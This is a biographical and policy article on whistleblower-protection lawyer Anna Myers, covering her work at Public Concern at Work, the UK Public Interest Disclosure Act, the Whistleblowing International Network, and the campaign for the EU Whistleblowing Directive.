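# Anna Myers: from Public Concern at Work to the Whistleblowing International Network

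## Public Concern at Work and the UK whistleblowing law

Anna Myers is a lawyer who works on protecting whistleblowers, people who report or disclose wrongdoing or threats to the public interest that they learned of through their work. Since 2013 she has headed the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN), a global network whose members are non-profit organisations that protect whistleblowers. Earlier she was Deputy Director of Public Concern at Work (PCaW), a London charity, now named Protect, that gives workers free legal advice on raising concerns. She worked there for roughly the first decade of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), the UK law that lets workers bring claims against employers who punish them for whistleblowing.

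Myers trained in Canada. In May 2023 she told a Canadian House of Commons committee that she had joined the Ontario bar, then moved to the Law Society of England and Wales, and had worked in the field for 23 years, which puts her start at about 2000 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #64 for Government Operations and Estimates*). An article by Steele in the social-work magazine Community Care, from about 2001, names her as PCaW's legal officer. By about 2006, when Hopkins interviewed her for the same magazine, she was deputy director. In November 2008 she represented the charity at a hearing in Moscow before a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, according to the resulting report, *The protection of "whistle-blowers"* (Omtzigt, 2009).

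Her biographies differ on how long she stayed at PCaW. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Stories*, a guide to which WIN contributed, gives eight years. The Government Accountability Project, a Washington whistleblower organisation where Myers later worked, gives nine. Neither dates her arrival or departure, but if she started in 2000, she would have left in 2008 or 2009. According to the Handbook, she also worked in Strasbourg for the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), the Council of Europe's anti-corruption body, while the Government Accountability Project describes her as GRECO's UK evaluator. The Centre for Free Expression's *Anna Myers* gives 2013 as the year she took charge of WIN.

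### The charity and its advice line

Protect's legal director, Raphael (2024), in *Witness Statement of Sybille Raphael*, defines whistleblowing as a worker raising concerns with someone in authority, inside or outside the organisation, about wrongdoing, risk or malpractice in the public interest. The definition excludes a patient who complains about a hospital and an employee whose grievance concerns only their own pay. Vandekerckhove, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Checkmate to Corruption*, a report to which Myers contributed other sections, explain that the work relationship matters because an employer has power over an insider that it lacks over a customer or a journalist, and the law has to correct for that. On their reading, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, was a whistleblower, but Julian Assange, who published other people's disclosures, was not.

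PCaW opened in 1993. When its founders proposed it in 1990, Hopkins writes, most people associated whistleblowing with officials who had leaked to the press and suffered badly for it. The argument changed after inquiries into the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, the Clapham rail crash and the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. Investigators learned that staff had known of the danger but had not felt able to raise it, or to persist when nobody took them seriously. They also found that nobody was accountable. Myers, speaking for the charity years later, told Hopkins that PCaW had set out to show the link between whistleblowing and accountability.

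Public Concern at Work's advice line came first. *Whistleblowing*, the organisation's study of its callers, describes how advisers ask what the concern is, how serious it is, whether it is continuing, whom the caller has told and how those people responded. Hopkins gives an example with the names changed. A care assistant saw a senior nurse, a friend of hers, sedate a resident without a prescription and put his hands around another resident's neck. The home had a new manager whom she barely knew. The adviser told her to write the incidents down accurately and asked whether she felt able to speak to the manager before going to the care inspectors. She spoke to the manager, who began investigating at once, and other staff came forward with incidents she had not known about. Ten months later a court jailed the nurse for two years.

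The advice line is free to callers, and Raphael says that training and consultancy for employers fund most of it. In Myers's time the charity also sold a policy pack, at £100 for voluntary child care providers and £200 for statutory ones. The work with employers had a purpose beyond income, because a worker whose line manager is the problem needs another route inside the organisation, and only the employer can create one. Myers made that case to employers repeatedly. According to Community Care, she told a conference in about 2001 that whistleblowers "should be treated as witnesses not complainants" and that staff needed a way past their line manager. Community Care also reported that, on another occasion, she advised employers to respect confidentiality but discourage anonymity, because an employer who does not know who raised a concern can neither protect that person nor ask for more detail.

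PCaW drew on the calls and its work with employers for the third part of its work, policy. In 2008 it published a code of practice for employers with the standards body BSI (Berry, 2008, *Whistleblower guidance marks decade of Public Interest Disclosure Act*). It could also be a persistent nuisance to government. In 2005 the Department of Trade and Industry apologised to the charity and offered compensation after the parliamentary ombudsman criticised the department's handling of PCaW's requests for information (Berry, 2005, *DTI admits misleading charity over whistleblowers information*).

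### How the Act works

The charity's largest policy success came before Myers arrived. Richard Shepherd, a backbench MP, introduced PIDA as a private member's bill, and PCaW was "instrumental" in getting it onto the statute book, according to Fraud Intelligence's *Whistling in the dark*. Myers entered the field about two years later, and no source gives her a part in the drafting. (She told the Canadian committee that UK law dated from 1993, but that is the year the charity was founded; the Act is from 1998.) In *Whistleblowers, like journalists, must be protected as part of the public interest*, an interview with the Foreign Policy Centre (Coughtrie and Myers, 2021), she said that the bill passed partly because it committed the government to no spending, and that nobody in government really took responsibility for it afterwards.

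PIDA protects workers, not only employees. Care Inspectorate Wales' *Whistleblowing guidance* lists former employees, temporary agency staff and contractors among those who may qualify. Volunteers and the genuinely self-employed mostly do not. The worker must disclose information about at least one of six things: a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the deliberate concealment of any of these. The event may be in the past or the future. Protection also depends on whom the worker tells, and the conditions are stricter the further the recipient is from the employer.

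Suppose Carol, an employee at a chemical plant, notices that the safety valves are marked as inspected on days when nobody inspected them, and she tells the plant manager. To be protected at this level, she needs only a reasonable belief that her information tends to show one of the six kinds of wrongdoing and that disclosing it is in the public interest, even if she turns out to be wrong. If an outside firm were legally responsible for the valves, she could go straight to that firm on the same terms. Myers singled out this feature of the Act for praise in 2021. Steele notes that staff of public bodies could also tell the responsible government department, which still counted as an internal disclosure.

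The manager does nothing, and Carol writes to the Health and Safety Executive. The Executive is a prescribed person, a regulator or other body named in UK law to which a worker can make a protected disclosure. To be protected, Carol must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the Executive's remit. The law does not require her to tell the manager first.

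Months pass and the dates on the valves are still false, so Carol talks to a newspaper. The law adds conditions at this level. She must not be acting for personal gain, and at least one of these must be true: she reasonably feared retaliation if she told her employer or the regulator, she reasonably feared a cover-up and no prescribed person existed, or she had already told one of them substantially the same thing. Carol meets the last condition. A tribunal would still ask whether going to the press was reasonable overall, and Steele lists what it would weigh, including how serious the concern was, whether the danger continued, and how the employer or regulator had responded. If the failure is exceptionally serious, a worker doesn't have to meet any of the three alternative conditions, but going to the press must still be reasonable. Workers do win cases at this level. In February 2025 a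 tribunal found for Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official who had gone to the BBC about the UK evacuation from Afghanistan. Protect's *Impact Report* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind.

If the plant then dismisses Carol, she can claim unfair dismissal however short her service, and the compensation has no upper limit. 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, counts both features among the attractions of whistleblowing claims. If she applies within seven days, she can also ask for interim relief, a temporary order that protects her job or pay until the tribunal decides the case. Workers can also claim for treatment short of dismissal, such as demotion.

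Myers told the Canadian committee, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that the worker must show that they raised a public interest concern and suffered for it, and the employer must then show that its treatment of them was fair and had nothing to do with the whistleblowing. Lawyers call this a reverse burden of proof, but it is less complete than her summary suggests, because an employee with too little service for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim has to prove that the whistleblowing was the main reason for the dismissal.

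Parliament amended the Act in 2013 to add the public interest condition that Carol had to meet. A 2002 ruling, Parkins v Sodexho, had allowed a disclosure about a breach of the worker's own contract to count, which meant, according to 11KBW, that almost any grievance might qualify. The 2013 reform also made employers liable for retaliation by a whistleblower's colleagues and removed the requirement that a disclosure be made in good faith. Myers told the Canadian MPs that this requirement had to be removed because employers' lawyers had used it to question the whistleblower's motives before anyone looked at the misconduct. A tribunal can still cut an award by up to a quarter if the disclosure was made in bad faith.

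### What happened to 1,000 callers

The fullest account of PCaW's callers covers a period just after Myers probably left. The charity and the University of Greenwich coded what callers had experienced before ringing the advice line, using 1,000 cases from between 20 August 2009 and 30 December 2010. Myers is not among the researchers credited on the report, published in 2013.

The 1,000 callers had raised their concerns 1,514 times. Of those attempts, 82% were internal, 15% went outside the organisation and 3% went to a union. 44% of callers had raised the matter once and 39% twice, while only 22 people had tried four times, so an employer usually gets one or two chances to listen. Only four callers had gone to the media first, which is very different from the public image of whistleblowers.

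Sixty per cent of callers reported no response from management to them personally, good or bad, and the most common response to the concern itself was inaction. Among the 40% who described a reaction, formal action such as demotion, suspension or disciplinary proceedings was the most frequent, at 33% after the first attempt and 50% after the third. Dismissal was the next most frequent, rising from 24% to 32%. However, the chance of some investigation also rose with persistence, from 20% at the first attempt to 52% at the third, so the callers who got furthest with the problem also ran the greatest personal risk. Those who went to a regulator first were dismissed less often and faced less formal reprisal, but met more ostracism and obstruction. Vandekerckhove and colleagues interpret this as employers becoming more careful once an outside body with legal standing is involved.

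These findings don't measure how British workplaces treat whistleblowers in general because, as the charity pointed out, people call an advice line when something is going wrong or they expect it to. Someone whose manager thanked them and fixed the fault has no reason to call. The researchers also knew the final outcome in only 62 cases. In half of those the wrongdoing had stopped, while most of the individuals were still struggling. Public Concern at Work responded by setting up an independent commission to review the law and practice of whistleblowing.

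### Criticism, defence and reform

A worker can use PIDA only after the employer has done the damage, which is the first objection many critics raise. In July 2019 the APPG for Whistleblowing, an informal cross-party group in Parliament, called the Act's remedies "mainly retrospective and largely not understood" and proposed an Independent Office for the Whistleblower with power to set standards and impose penalties. Its survey drew 336 responses, mostly from people already unhappy with the system, so it is better evidence of how the law fails than of how often it fails. Legal costs make these late remedies harder to obtain. Raphael describes whistleblowing claims as very hard to win without a lawyer, and 44% of the Protect callers who disclosed their income in 2025 earned less than £30,000.

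PIDA also imposes no general duty to investigate or act on a concern. If Carol's employer had ignored her warning about the valves but left her in her job, it would have broken no whistleblowing law. The APPG on Whistleblowing counts the lack of such a duty among the Act's "fundamental inadequacies". Whistleblowers were ignored or too scared to speak in the scandals over the Post Office's Horizon computer system, the collapse of the contractor Carillion and the Lucy Letby case. Protect puts the public cost of the three at £426 million, including inquiries, police work and compensation. It is hard to say how much of that a duty to investigate would have saved.

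PIDA also leaves some people unprotected. Protect blames this on the bill being rushed through Parliament with little debate over who should qualify, and wants the law to protect anyone who might see harm in a work-related setting. In April 2025 the Court of Appeal confirmed, in Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council, that job applicants outside the National Health Service have no protection, which matters to anyone blacklisted by an industry. There are also gaps at the middle level, where Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework* found no specific prescribed person for retail, construction, manufacturing or technology.

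Guy Dehn, PCaW's director when the Act turned ten, defended it by telling Fraud Intelligence that no scandal since the Act had matched the baby deaths at Bristol Royal Infirmary or the murders by the GP Harold Shipman. That argument is weaker now, because the parliamentary group's list of later failures includes the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal. A better defence comes from the caller study, whose researchers suggested that employers' preference for action short of dismissal might reflect fear of a PIDA claim. The parliamentary group also conceded that many countries had modelled their laws on the UK's.

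In about 2001 Myers told Steele that the law was working well. By June 2021 she thought it was "really advanced in some areas" but needed a refresh. The strengths she named were the right to approach whoever is legally responsible and the protection against gagging clauses. Her first request to the UK government was for protection against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which companies and wealthy individuals bring to silence criticism or disclosure. This protection would fall outside the Act. On PIDA, she argued that punishing employers for retaliating against "one whistleblower at a time" reinforces the idea that the matter is only about that individual. She wanted organisations to be held accountable for how they run their whistleblowing systems, whether or not they had wronged a particular person, and said Australia and the new EU Directive were already moving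 in this direction.

In 2025 the House of Lords voted for part of this, stronger requirements on employers to investigate whistleblowing concerns, but the Commons overturned the amendment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 did make explicit that sexual harassment can be the subject of a protected disclosure. Otherwise, as of late 2026, the three levels are much as the 2013 reform left them. The Court of Appeal has questioned the long-standing right of dismissed employees to sue the individual who decided to dismiss them, and the case has gone to the Supreme Court. The government has admitted that the law does not work as well as it could, and its Anti-Corruption Strategy of December 2025 commits it to look at opportunities for reform by 2027.

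## How the Whistleblowing International Network is built

The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) grew out of a small group of non-profits that had built up legal and policy expertise on whistleblowing from as early as the 1980s. WIN says these groups did their best to share what they knew across borders, and that they formed the network because the growing importance of whistleblowing made working together urgent. Much of their expertise is about how laws go wrong in practice. In 2023, for example, Myers told Canadian MPs how employers' lawyers had exploited Britain's good-faith test.

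The Centre for Free Expression, based at Toronto Metropolitan University, credits five whistleblower protection organisations with founding WIN, but neither it nor WIN's own history names them. In 2020, WIN's early trustees included Tom Devine, Annegret Falter and David Hutton. The Tech Worker Handbook lists Devine as legal director of the Government Accountability Project, Falter as chair of Germany's Whistleblower-Netzwerk, and Hutton as a senior fellow at the Centre for Free Expression. Their organisations may have been among the five, but a seat on the board doesn't prove it. The Handbook calls Myers WIN's founder, while the Government Accountability Project says that she "helped establish" it, which fits better with a network that five organisations set up together.

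Sources also give two starting dates for WIN. Myers has headed it since 2013, but WIN describes itself as established in 2018, the year it registered as a charity. Open Charities' *Whistleblowing International Network*, a copy of the Scottish register entry, gives the registration date as 1 August 2018. Before then, WIN seems to have been a joint project with a director but no separate legal existence. The Government Accountability Project may have employed Myers while she ran the network, since its biography of her, written in 2015 or later, lists her post as director of WIN.

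Two grants paid for the new charity's first three years. WIN's *Trustees' Annual Report* for 2019–20 records €150,000 from the Charles Léopold Mayer Foundation (FPH) and $150,000 from the Open Society Foundations, both given over three years "to establish WIN". Some of the money went on a first conference for practitioners in Glasgow in September 2019, which drew 75 delegates from 28 countries. The support committee of Antoine Deltour, who had exposed Luxembourg's tax deals with multinational companies, also gave WIN £4,295 in thanks for its work on whistleblower protection.

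### Who can join, and who decides

A WIN Member is a national non-profit that gives whistleblowers free legal advice or direct access to it. WIN's guidance for applicants, *Register Interest*, requires a proper lawyer-client relationship, though the help can range from early advice to representation in formal proceedings. A WIN Associate is a national or international non-profit that supports whistleblower protection in other ways, such as advocacy, research or investigation. University programmes can also qualify. Individuals, for-profit businesses and government bodies cannot join, which excludes commercial law firms that specialise in whistleblowing cases and regulators that receive disclosures.

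Members elect a majority of the trustees from among themselves, and the board appoints the rest. Associates cannot vote but can put themselves forward for ad hoc committees. Organisations that deal with individual whistleblowers therefore control the network, even if Associates outnumber them.

WIN charges no joining fee but admits organisations by invitation only, after it has worked with them for a while and the board has vetted them. Applicants must show that they are registered non-profits with full-time staff, a budget and an active website. The staffing rule is probably hard on volunteer groups, which may be the only ones in a country where whistleblowing work is new.

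Australia's Human Rights Law Centre joined as a Member in July 2023, after WIN's membership committee unanimously endorsed it. WIN had already helped it design the Whistleblower Project, a legal service due to open that August. In its current guidance, WIN asks prospective Members for evidence of ongoing casework, so either the rules were looser in 2023 or the committee was willing to admit an organisation on the basis of a planned service that WIN had helped design. In the announcement, Myers argued that a well-drafted law achieves little unless civil society groups keep working to make it effective. This is the main argument for a network like WIN, and PIDA's history supports it.

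Published figures for the network's size differ, partly because they count different things. In September 2022 the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN, 2022) told a meeting of the International Labour Organization that it connected organisations and practitioners across more than 50 countries. Only fourteen of the organisations gave direct access to free legal advice. In a July 2023 announcement, the Human Rights Law Centre said WIN had members in more than 25 countries, a figure WIN also uses on its website. WIN's *Annual Report and Accounts* for the year to August 2024 lists 38 organisations on five continents. In an undated biography, the Centre for Free Expression gives the highest count of organisations, over 60 Members and Associates from 33 countries. If that figure is the most recent, the network has grown by more than half since 2024.

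The Members are varied. The Government Accountability Project, founded in 1977, campaigns for whistleblower laws in the United States and abroad, and supports individuals. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, founded in 2006, combines an advisory service with expert reports, school workshops and a travelling exhibition of cases, according to WIN's *Whistleblower Netzwerk E.V (Germany)*. Serbia's Pištaljka ("The Whistle") is a news outlet with its own legal service.

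### Money and staff

WIN is very small for an organisation with this reach. In the year to 31 August 2024 it received £83,992 and spent £78,487, including £65,632 on staff. Open Charities lists three employees for that year. It lists none for the previous two years, which seems inconsistent with the £90,221 WIN spent on staff in 2022–23.

FPH gave £42,093 and the Joffe Charitable Trust, a British foundation, gave £37,000, together making up 94% of the total income. Fees brought in another £4,567, down from £15,274 a year earlier. WIN's *Trustees' Annual Report* for 2022–23 shows that the International Federation of Accountants, for which WIN wrote a report on whistleblower protection laws, paid the most in fees that year, and that the Open Society money had stopped by then.

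Neither of the two remaining sources looks secure. FPH's core grant in the 2024 accounts was for a single year. Joffe's two-year grant of £70,000 ended in February 2025. The Joffe Charitable Trust's *Trustees' annual report* (2026) says that the trust is spending all its resources and expects to close. At the end of August 2024, WIN held £29,848 in unrestricted funds, enough for about four and a half months at that year's rate of spending.

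### What happens to a request for help

Suppose an accountant at a hospital in Belgrade writes to WIN because the hospital is paying for scanners that never arrive. *Guide to WIN* directs whistleblowers like him to WIN's list of organisations by country, and says that WIN does not provide legal advice, money or investigations.

In Serbia that means Pištaljka, which has offered free legal aid, including representation in court, since 2014. According to WIN's *Pištaljka (Serbia)*, it has advised more than 2,000 clients and successfully defended more than 40 whistleblowers against retaliation. It has also published over 1,000 investigative stories, many of them based on whistleblowers' tips. Milan could therefore get legal help and have his story published there, though he might not want both.

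Sending him to Belgrade makes sense because protections and deadlines differ from country to country, and three people in Glasgow could not keep up with them all. But the extra step takes time. A dismissed British worker has seven days to apply for interim relief, and WIN warns that it can't guarantee a quick reply, so someone who wrote to WIN instead of calling Protect could lose that remedy while waiting.

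WIN does more when a case crosses borders. If the company that sold the missing scanners is in another country and sues Milan there, Serbian law may not help him much. WIN told the 2022 meeting that it had seen several cases of people who were treated as protected witnesses in one country while facing legal harassment in another. In such cases, WIN can connect organisations in the two countries and join their advocacy where it thinks international support or expertise could help.

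In 2022–23 WIN also took part in a joint brief to the International Labour Organization's tribunal in Zambon v World Health Organization. The tribunal hears employment disputes between international organisations and their staff, who generally cannot sue in national courts. WIN describes the brief as the first that civil society organisations had jointly submitted to the tribunal. Such a brief gives the judges legal arguments without making WIN the whistleblower's lawyer.

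If Milan lived in a country without a Member, WIN could do much less for him. An Associate there might know the local press and politics, but it need not have lawyers who take cases. One of the network's international organisations might help, but a foreign lawyer can rarely represent someone in a local court. WIN has no fund to pay a private lawyer. In 2022, fourteen organisations in the network offered free legal advice, so even if each was in a different country, most countries had none. WIN says it hopes to cover more countries as it builds relationships with local groups.

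Whistleblowers who have a local organisation may still not get help. In May 2026 WIN published *Civil Society on the Frontlines of Whistleblowing*, which Myers wrote with Juliette Decoster of WIN and Taymi Milán and Kate Kenny of the University of Galway. Fifty organisations in 25 countries answered its 64 questions, and the report describes them as a "diverse but fragile ecosystem" in which small groups do a disproportionate share of the work. *WIN Launches New Report on Civil Society Organisations* (2026) quotes the foreword by Raymond Zondo, a former Chief Justice of South Africa, who wrote that whistleblowers in different countries face very similar challenges. The survey relies on what organisations said about themselves, and WIN has an interest in showing that they need support, although its own accounts also suggest that they do.

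### Partners and joint projects

With so little money, WIN does much of its work jointly. In 2022–23 it held a seminar with Protect on whether to pay whistleblowers rewards, as the United States does, and a one-day meeting with the Nigerian organisation AFRICMIL on whistleblowing legislation in Nigeria. In Canada, Myers sits on the steering committee for the Centre for Free Expression's whistleblowing work and on its working group on protection in the private sector, and Hutton, the Centre's senior fellow, is a trustee of WIN.

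Myers also chairs Climate Whistleblowers, a Paris non-profit that supports people who disclose wrongdoing that worsens the climate crisis. InfluenceWatch's *Climate Whistleblowers* lists her as chair, citing the group's own March 2024 page on its people. The group is a sister organisation of the Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa. It was founded in March 2023, according to WIN's *Climate Whistleblowers*, and launched publicly on 5 June. Two days later, the climate news site DeSmog published *Why We're Supporting Climate Whistleblowers* (Myers, Bourdan-Fattal and Thulliez, 2023), which Myers wrote with the group's two co-founders.

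Climate Whistleblowers gives whistleblowers secure channels, brings lawsuits on their behalf and takes their disclosures to the media, which WIN can't do. Its published work includes an investigative series on audit firms' manipulated environmental assessments and Polina Zabrodskaya's disclosures about greenwashing in advertising. It is nevertheless an Associate of WIN rather than a Member, presumably because Members have to be national organisations. It also began with better funding. InfluenceWatch reports that Open Society granted it $410,000 over three years in 2023, which is more per year than WIN's whole income in 2023–24.

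WIN reaches people outside the network through the podcast *Whistleblowing Now and Then*, which it launched in 2019–20 and Myers hosts. A special three-episode series, made with the historian Kaeten Mistry of the University of East Anglia, covered national security whistleblowing. The third season is a joint project with the European Whistleblowing Institute (EWI), whose executive director, Vigjilenca Abazi, presents it with Myers. The *Season 3 Teaser* objects to the usual picture of the whistleblower as a lone hero, because regulators, lawyers, unions, academics and civil society groups all affect whether speaking up works. The season examines the role of each, and in one episode Matthew Caruana Galizia discusses the role of journalists.

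The European Whistleblowing Institute (EWI) is a research and teaching body. Its *We are EWI* says that organisations with 50 or more employees must have a "whistleblower officer", and the institute wants to help create a legal profession in Europe to meet that need. EWI's founding date is slightly unclear, because Maynooth University gives December 2023 but also describes the co-founders gathering for their annual team meeting a month earlier.

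As part of its teaching, EWI created the Myers Moot Court Competition, named in tribute to Myers. In a moot, law students argue an invented case before a panel of judges. According to Irish Legal News' *Law Society of Ireland team wins Europe's first EU whistleblowing law moot* (2026), 32 teams from 15 institutions in ten countries registered for the first competition, and there was no room for others that wanted to enter. Nine teams, from Croatia, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland, competed before a simulated European Court of Justice in Dublin's Four Courts on 28 February 2026. Gerard Hogan, a judge of Ireland's Supreme Court, presided over the final, which Patrick Quigley and Emma Worrall won for the Law Society of Ireland. The European Commission co-funds both the competition and the podcast's third season through one project, BRIGHT.

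## Campaigns for international and European protection

Students in the Myers Moot argue about EU whistleblowing law, which rests mainly on the EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019. Myers and WIN campaigned for the Directive, which sets minimum whistleblower protection for all EU member states. Myers set out much of the reasoning behind the campaign in *Checkmate to Corruption*, which Vandekerckhove and colleagues wrote in 2016 for Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions. She co-wrote the second section and wrote the fourth alone.

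### Protection as a worker's right

Whistleblowers may report unsafe machinery, polluted water or stolen public money, so governments often claim not to know which area of law whistleblower protection belongs in. Myers argued in 2016, and again in 2025, that it belongs in labour law. She argues that legislation has worked best where it concentrated on workers' rights against retaliation. She traces the idea to the International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on dismissal, under which complaining about an employer is not a valid reason to dismiss someone. The convention also says that, where possible, the employer should have to prove the reason for the dismissal.

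Myers also treats whistleblowing as a matter of free expression, and wrote in an article before the Directive's adoption that protection had to rest on free speech and the public's right to know. This view is compatible with the labour-law approach. Free expression explains why the public should care, but a dismissed nurse needs a body that can order her employer to pay her, as employment courts already do. Vigjilenca Abazi of the European Whistleblowing Institute is less comfortable with the labour-law approach, and complains in *Reflections from the European Whistleblowing Conference* (2025) that the law too often confines a democratic act to the relationship between employer and employee. A broad definition of "worker" meets part of this objection. Ireland's 2014 law, which Myers praises, covers contractors, agency staff and people on work experience.

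If whistleblower protection is a labour right, unions should defend it. Myers's main reason is that whistleblowers are usually isolated, while unions act collectively. Unions that help write a law also know how it is meant to work, and can often protect a member without going to court. Serbia's justice ministry included the major unions in its drafting group of more than 20 people, alongside judges, employers and civil society. But many unions have needed persuading. Polish union representatives surveyed by the Stefan Batory Foundation were unsure who counted as a whistleblower and tended to be suspicious of whistleblowers.

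By 2025 Myers was emphasising a third element more, enforceable duties on organisations. Under Australian law since 2019, a company can be liable if it fails to take reasonable steps to stop one employee from retaliating against another. To meet that duty, it needs a policy in place before anyone blows the whistle.

### Protection or payment

The United States also pays some whistleblowers. Under its False Claims Act, someone who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In the section they wrote together, Myers and Wim Vandekerckhove cite research that put the benefits of the Act's whistleblower provisions at 14 to 52 times their cost between 1997 and 2001. They also draw on Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation who wants companies to have a reason to confess before their staff report them. They use this material to show that whistleblowing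 is worth its cost, and take no position on rewards.

Protection at best puts whistleblowers back where they were, often years later, so it gives them no financial reason to take the risk. A reward gives them one, but only where there is money to recover. If a care assistant reports a colleague for sedating residents, there may be no money for the state to share with her, and she still needs her job. The benefit figures also contain little information about how whistleblowers fared.

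Myers and Vandekerckhove put more emphasis on preventing the loss. Employees of the baby food company Beech-Nut told managers that a product sold as "100% pure" contained sugar water instead of apple concentrate. The managers estimated that recalling and destroying it would cost $3.5 million, and kept selling it. The legal action that followed cost the company $25 million. Such cases are persuasive, but they are selected because they ended badly, and Myers and Vandekerckhove concede that no research allows a precise analysis.

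### Six tests of a whistleblower law

Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project wrote the report's third section, on how to tell a real whistleblower law from a token one. He calls token laws "cardboard shields" because workers take risks thinking the law protects them, then lose before a court that formally endorses the retaliation. Devine rates each country on six tests. A score of 1 means a thorough effort to meet the standard, 2 means the law accepts the standard in principle but is incomplete, and 3 means the provision is missing, too vague or counterproductive.

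| Test | What a good law does | Britain's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Makes the employer prove innocent motives once the whistleblower shows that retaliation played any part | 3 |
| Forum | Gives the case to an unbiased decision-maker | 2 |
| Final relief | Restores everything the whistleblower lost, including reputation and legal costs | 1 |
| Interim relief | Protects the whistleblower until the case ends, so the employer gains nothing by delay | 1 |
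| Corrective action | Obliges a responsible body to act on the evidence and keep the whistleblower informed | 3 |
| Training and outreach | Teaches workers, managers and judges how the law works | 3 |

Most of Britain's ratings fit PIDA's provisions, which include unlimited compensation and interim relief but no general duty to investigate. The 3 for burden of proof seems harsh, since PIDA reverses the burden in many cases. However, standards on this test were low in most countries. Of the 31 countries in Devine's table (his text says 33), only Serbia and the United States got a 1.

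Ratings like these help a government see which part of its law to repair, but they are less useful for ranking countries. Devine acknowledges that a country may get a 3 because an older law already provides the right, so a 3 doesn't prove that workers lack it. Adding up the scores also treats all six tests as equal, although Devine thinks interim relief and training matter most.

The ratings don't measure what happens at work either. Britain and Norway both score a total of 13 on the six tests, yet the report cites a Norwegian study that found retaliation against 7–18% of whistleblowers, compared with 35–40% in British research. The British figure comes from people who rang a helpline, so the real gap is probably smaller. But the report attributes Norway's low rate partly to its very high union membership, which none of the six tests measures. This lends some support to Myers's argument about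 unions.

### From Strasbourg to Brussels

In April 2014 the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, issued a Recommendation that was the first European instrument to set out a full framework for protecting whistleblowers. Its 29 principles cover anyone who works in the public or private sector, paid or unpaid, and recognise reports to the employer, to a regulator and to the public. The Recommendation also calls for interim relief, and for the employer to bear the burden of proof once the whistleblower gives reasonable grounds to suspect retaliation. But it does not bind governments, and it recommends only that they encourage employers to set up reporting procedures.

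Myers was a consultant on the Recommendation, according to the Government Accountability Project. She probably advised the drafters rather than writing the text, since the Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014) says that members of its legal co-operation committee prepared it, with a consultation of practitioners in May 2013. The Government Accountability Project also says that she "worked with" the UN's drugs and crime office on its 2015 guide to protecting people who report corruption, while a speaker profile for Dataharvest, a journalism conference, says that she drafted it. In 2022 the Council of Europe issued an evaluation of national laws since the Recommendation, which its *World Whistleblower Day 2022* (2022) says Myers prepared.

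Many languages lack a respectable word for a whistleblower. WIN's experts supplied most of the terms listed in the Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2015), a guide for governments. The Dutch say *klokkenluider*, a bell-ringer, and Polish campaigners borrowed *sygnalista*, a signaller in the navy or aviation. The guide also names five organisations among WIN's founders: Public Concern at Work, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the Government Accountability Project, South Africa's Open Democracy Advice Centre and Canada's Federal Accountability Initiative for Reform. The Centre for Free Expression also gives the number of founders as five.

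The EU can bind its member states, but in 2016 few people expected it to do so on whistleblower protection. On 4 May that year, a small group of campaigners met in the European Parliament to promote a draft directive from the Greens/EFA group. Abazi, who was there, recalls that governments used doubts about the EU's legal powers to hide their political reluctance. Devine gave the draft a 3 for interim relief, which the final Directive does provide.

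Public opinion had begun to change with Snowden's disclosures in 2013 and the prosecution of Antoine Deltour over Luxembourg's tax deals. The EU's directive on trade secrets then alarmed unions and journalists. Myers objected that most civil society groups in the field had not known about the directive while officials were drafting it. She also objected that it turned large amounts of information into private property, and she did not think protecting whistleblowers was a fair exchange for such limits on public access.

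Eurocadres, a European union body for professionals and managers, brought the opponents together. More than 40 organisations supported its campaign by late 2016, and Transparency International EU later counted 89 unions and non-governmental organisations in the coalition, including WIN. The European Commission proposed a directive in April 2018, which Eurocadres' *New petition on whistleblower protection* calls a good starting point that clearly needed improving. A petition for a better directive gathered 280,000 signatures, as the coalition's website reported in *Handover of 280,000 petition signatures calling for a better directive*. Parliament approved the directive on 16 April 2019.

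Vandekerckhove's *Is it freedom?*, a study of the campaign, concentrates on two of the coalition's struggles. One was over what kinds of wrongdoing the law should cover. The result was limited, because the Directive applies only to breaches of EU law. The other was over the order in which a worker may approach the employer, the authorities and the public. The final text lets workers go straight to an authority.

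Abazi credits Myers, Devine and Marie Terracol of Transparency International, among others, with a "critical role" in building the consensus behind the Directive. Abazi was a colleague in the campaign and now presents a podcast with Myers, so her account is well informed but sympathetic. Myers credited civil society as a whole in the Whistleblowing International Network's *New EU Directive on whistleblower protection* (2019), and warned that the Directive's text was not perfect.

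### What the Directive requires

The Directive requires public bodies and private organisations with at least 50 workers to have a confidential internal channel for reports. A technician who finds falsified safety tests at a food company with 80 staff could use this channel. The company would have to acknowledge her report within seven days, follow it up, and tell her what it was doing within three months of the acknowledgement. She could also bypass the company and go to the responsible authority, which would have the same deadlines but could take up to six months to give feedback if it had good reason. If she gets no proper response in time, the Directive protects her when she goes public. She can go public at once if, for example, she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent.

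Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, only the staff authorised to handle a report may know the whistleblower's identity, unless the whistleblower consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. If the law requires disclosure, they must normally warn the whistleblower first. Each member state decides whether organisations have to accept anonymous reports, but the Directive still protects people who report anonymously and are later identified.

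If the company dismisses the technician, it must prove that the dismissal was not retaliation. Her motive for reporting is irrelevant. She is also immune from claims such as defamation or breach of confidence if she had reasonable grounds for her report. States must penalise anyone who obstructs a report, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings or reveals a whistleblower's identity. The Directive sets no amounts and requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

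### Six years of results

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to put the Directive into national law. Myers says three of the 27 met the deadline, but Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, published by WIN, says four. Estonia and Poland were about three years late. The Commission opened proceedings against 24 states, and the EU's Court of Justice fined six. All 27 now have a law, although only eight had a comprehensive one before.

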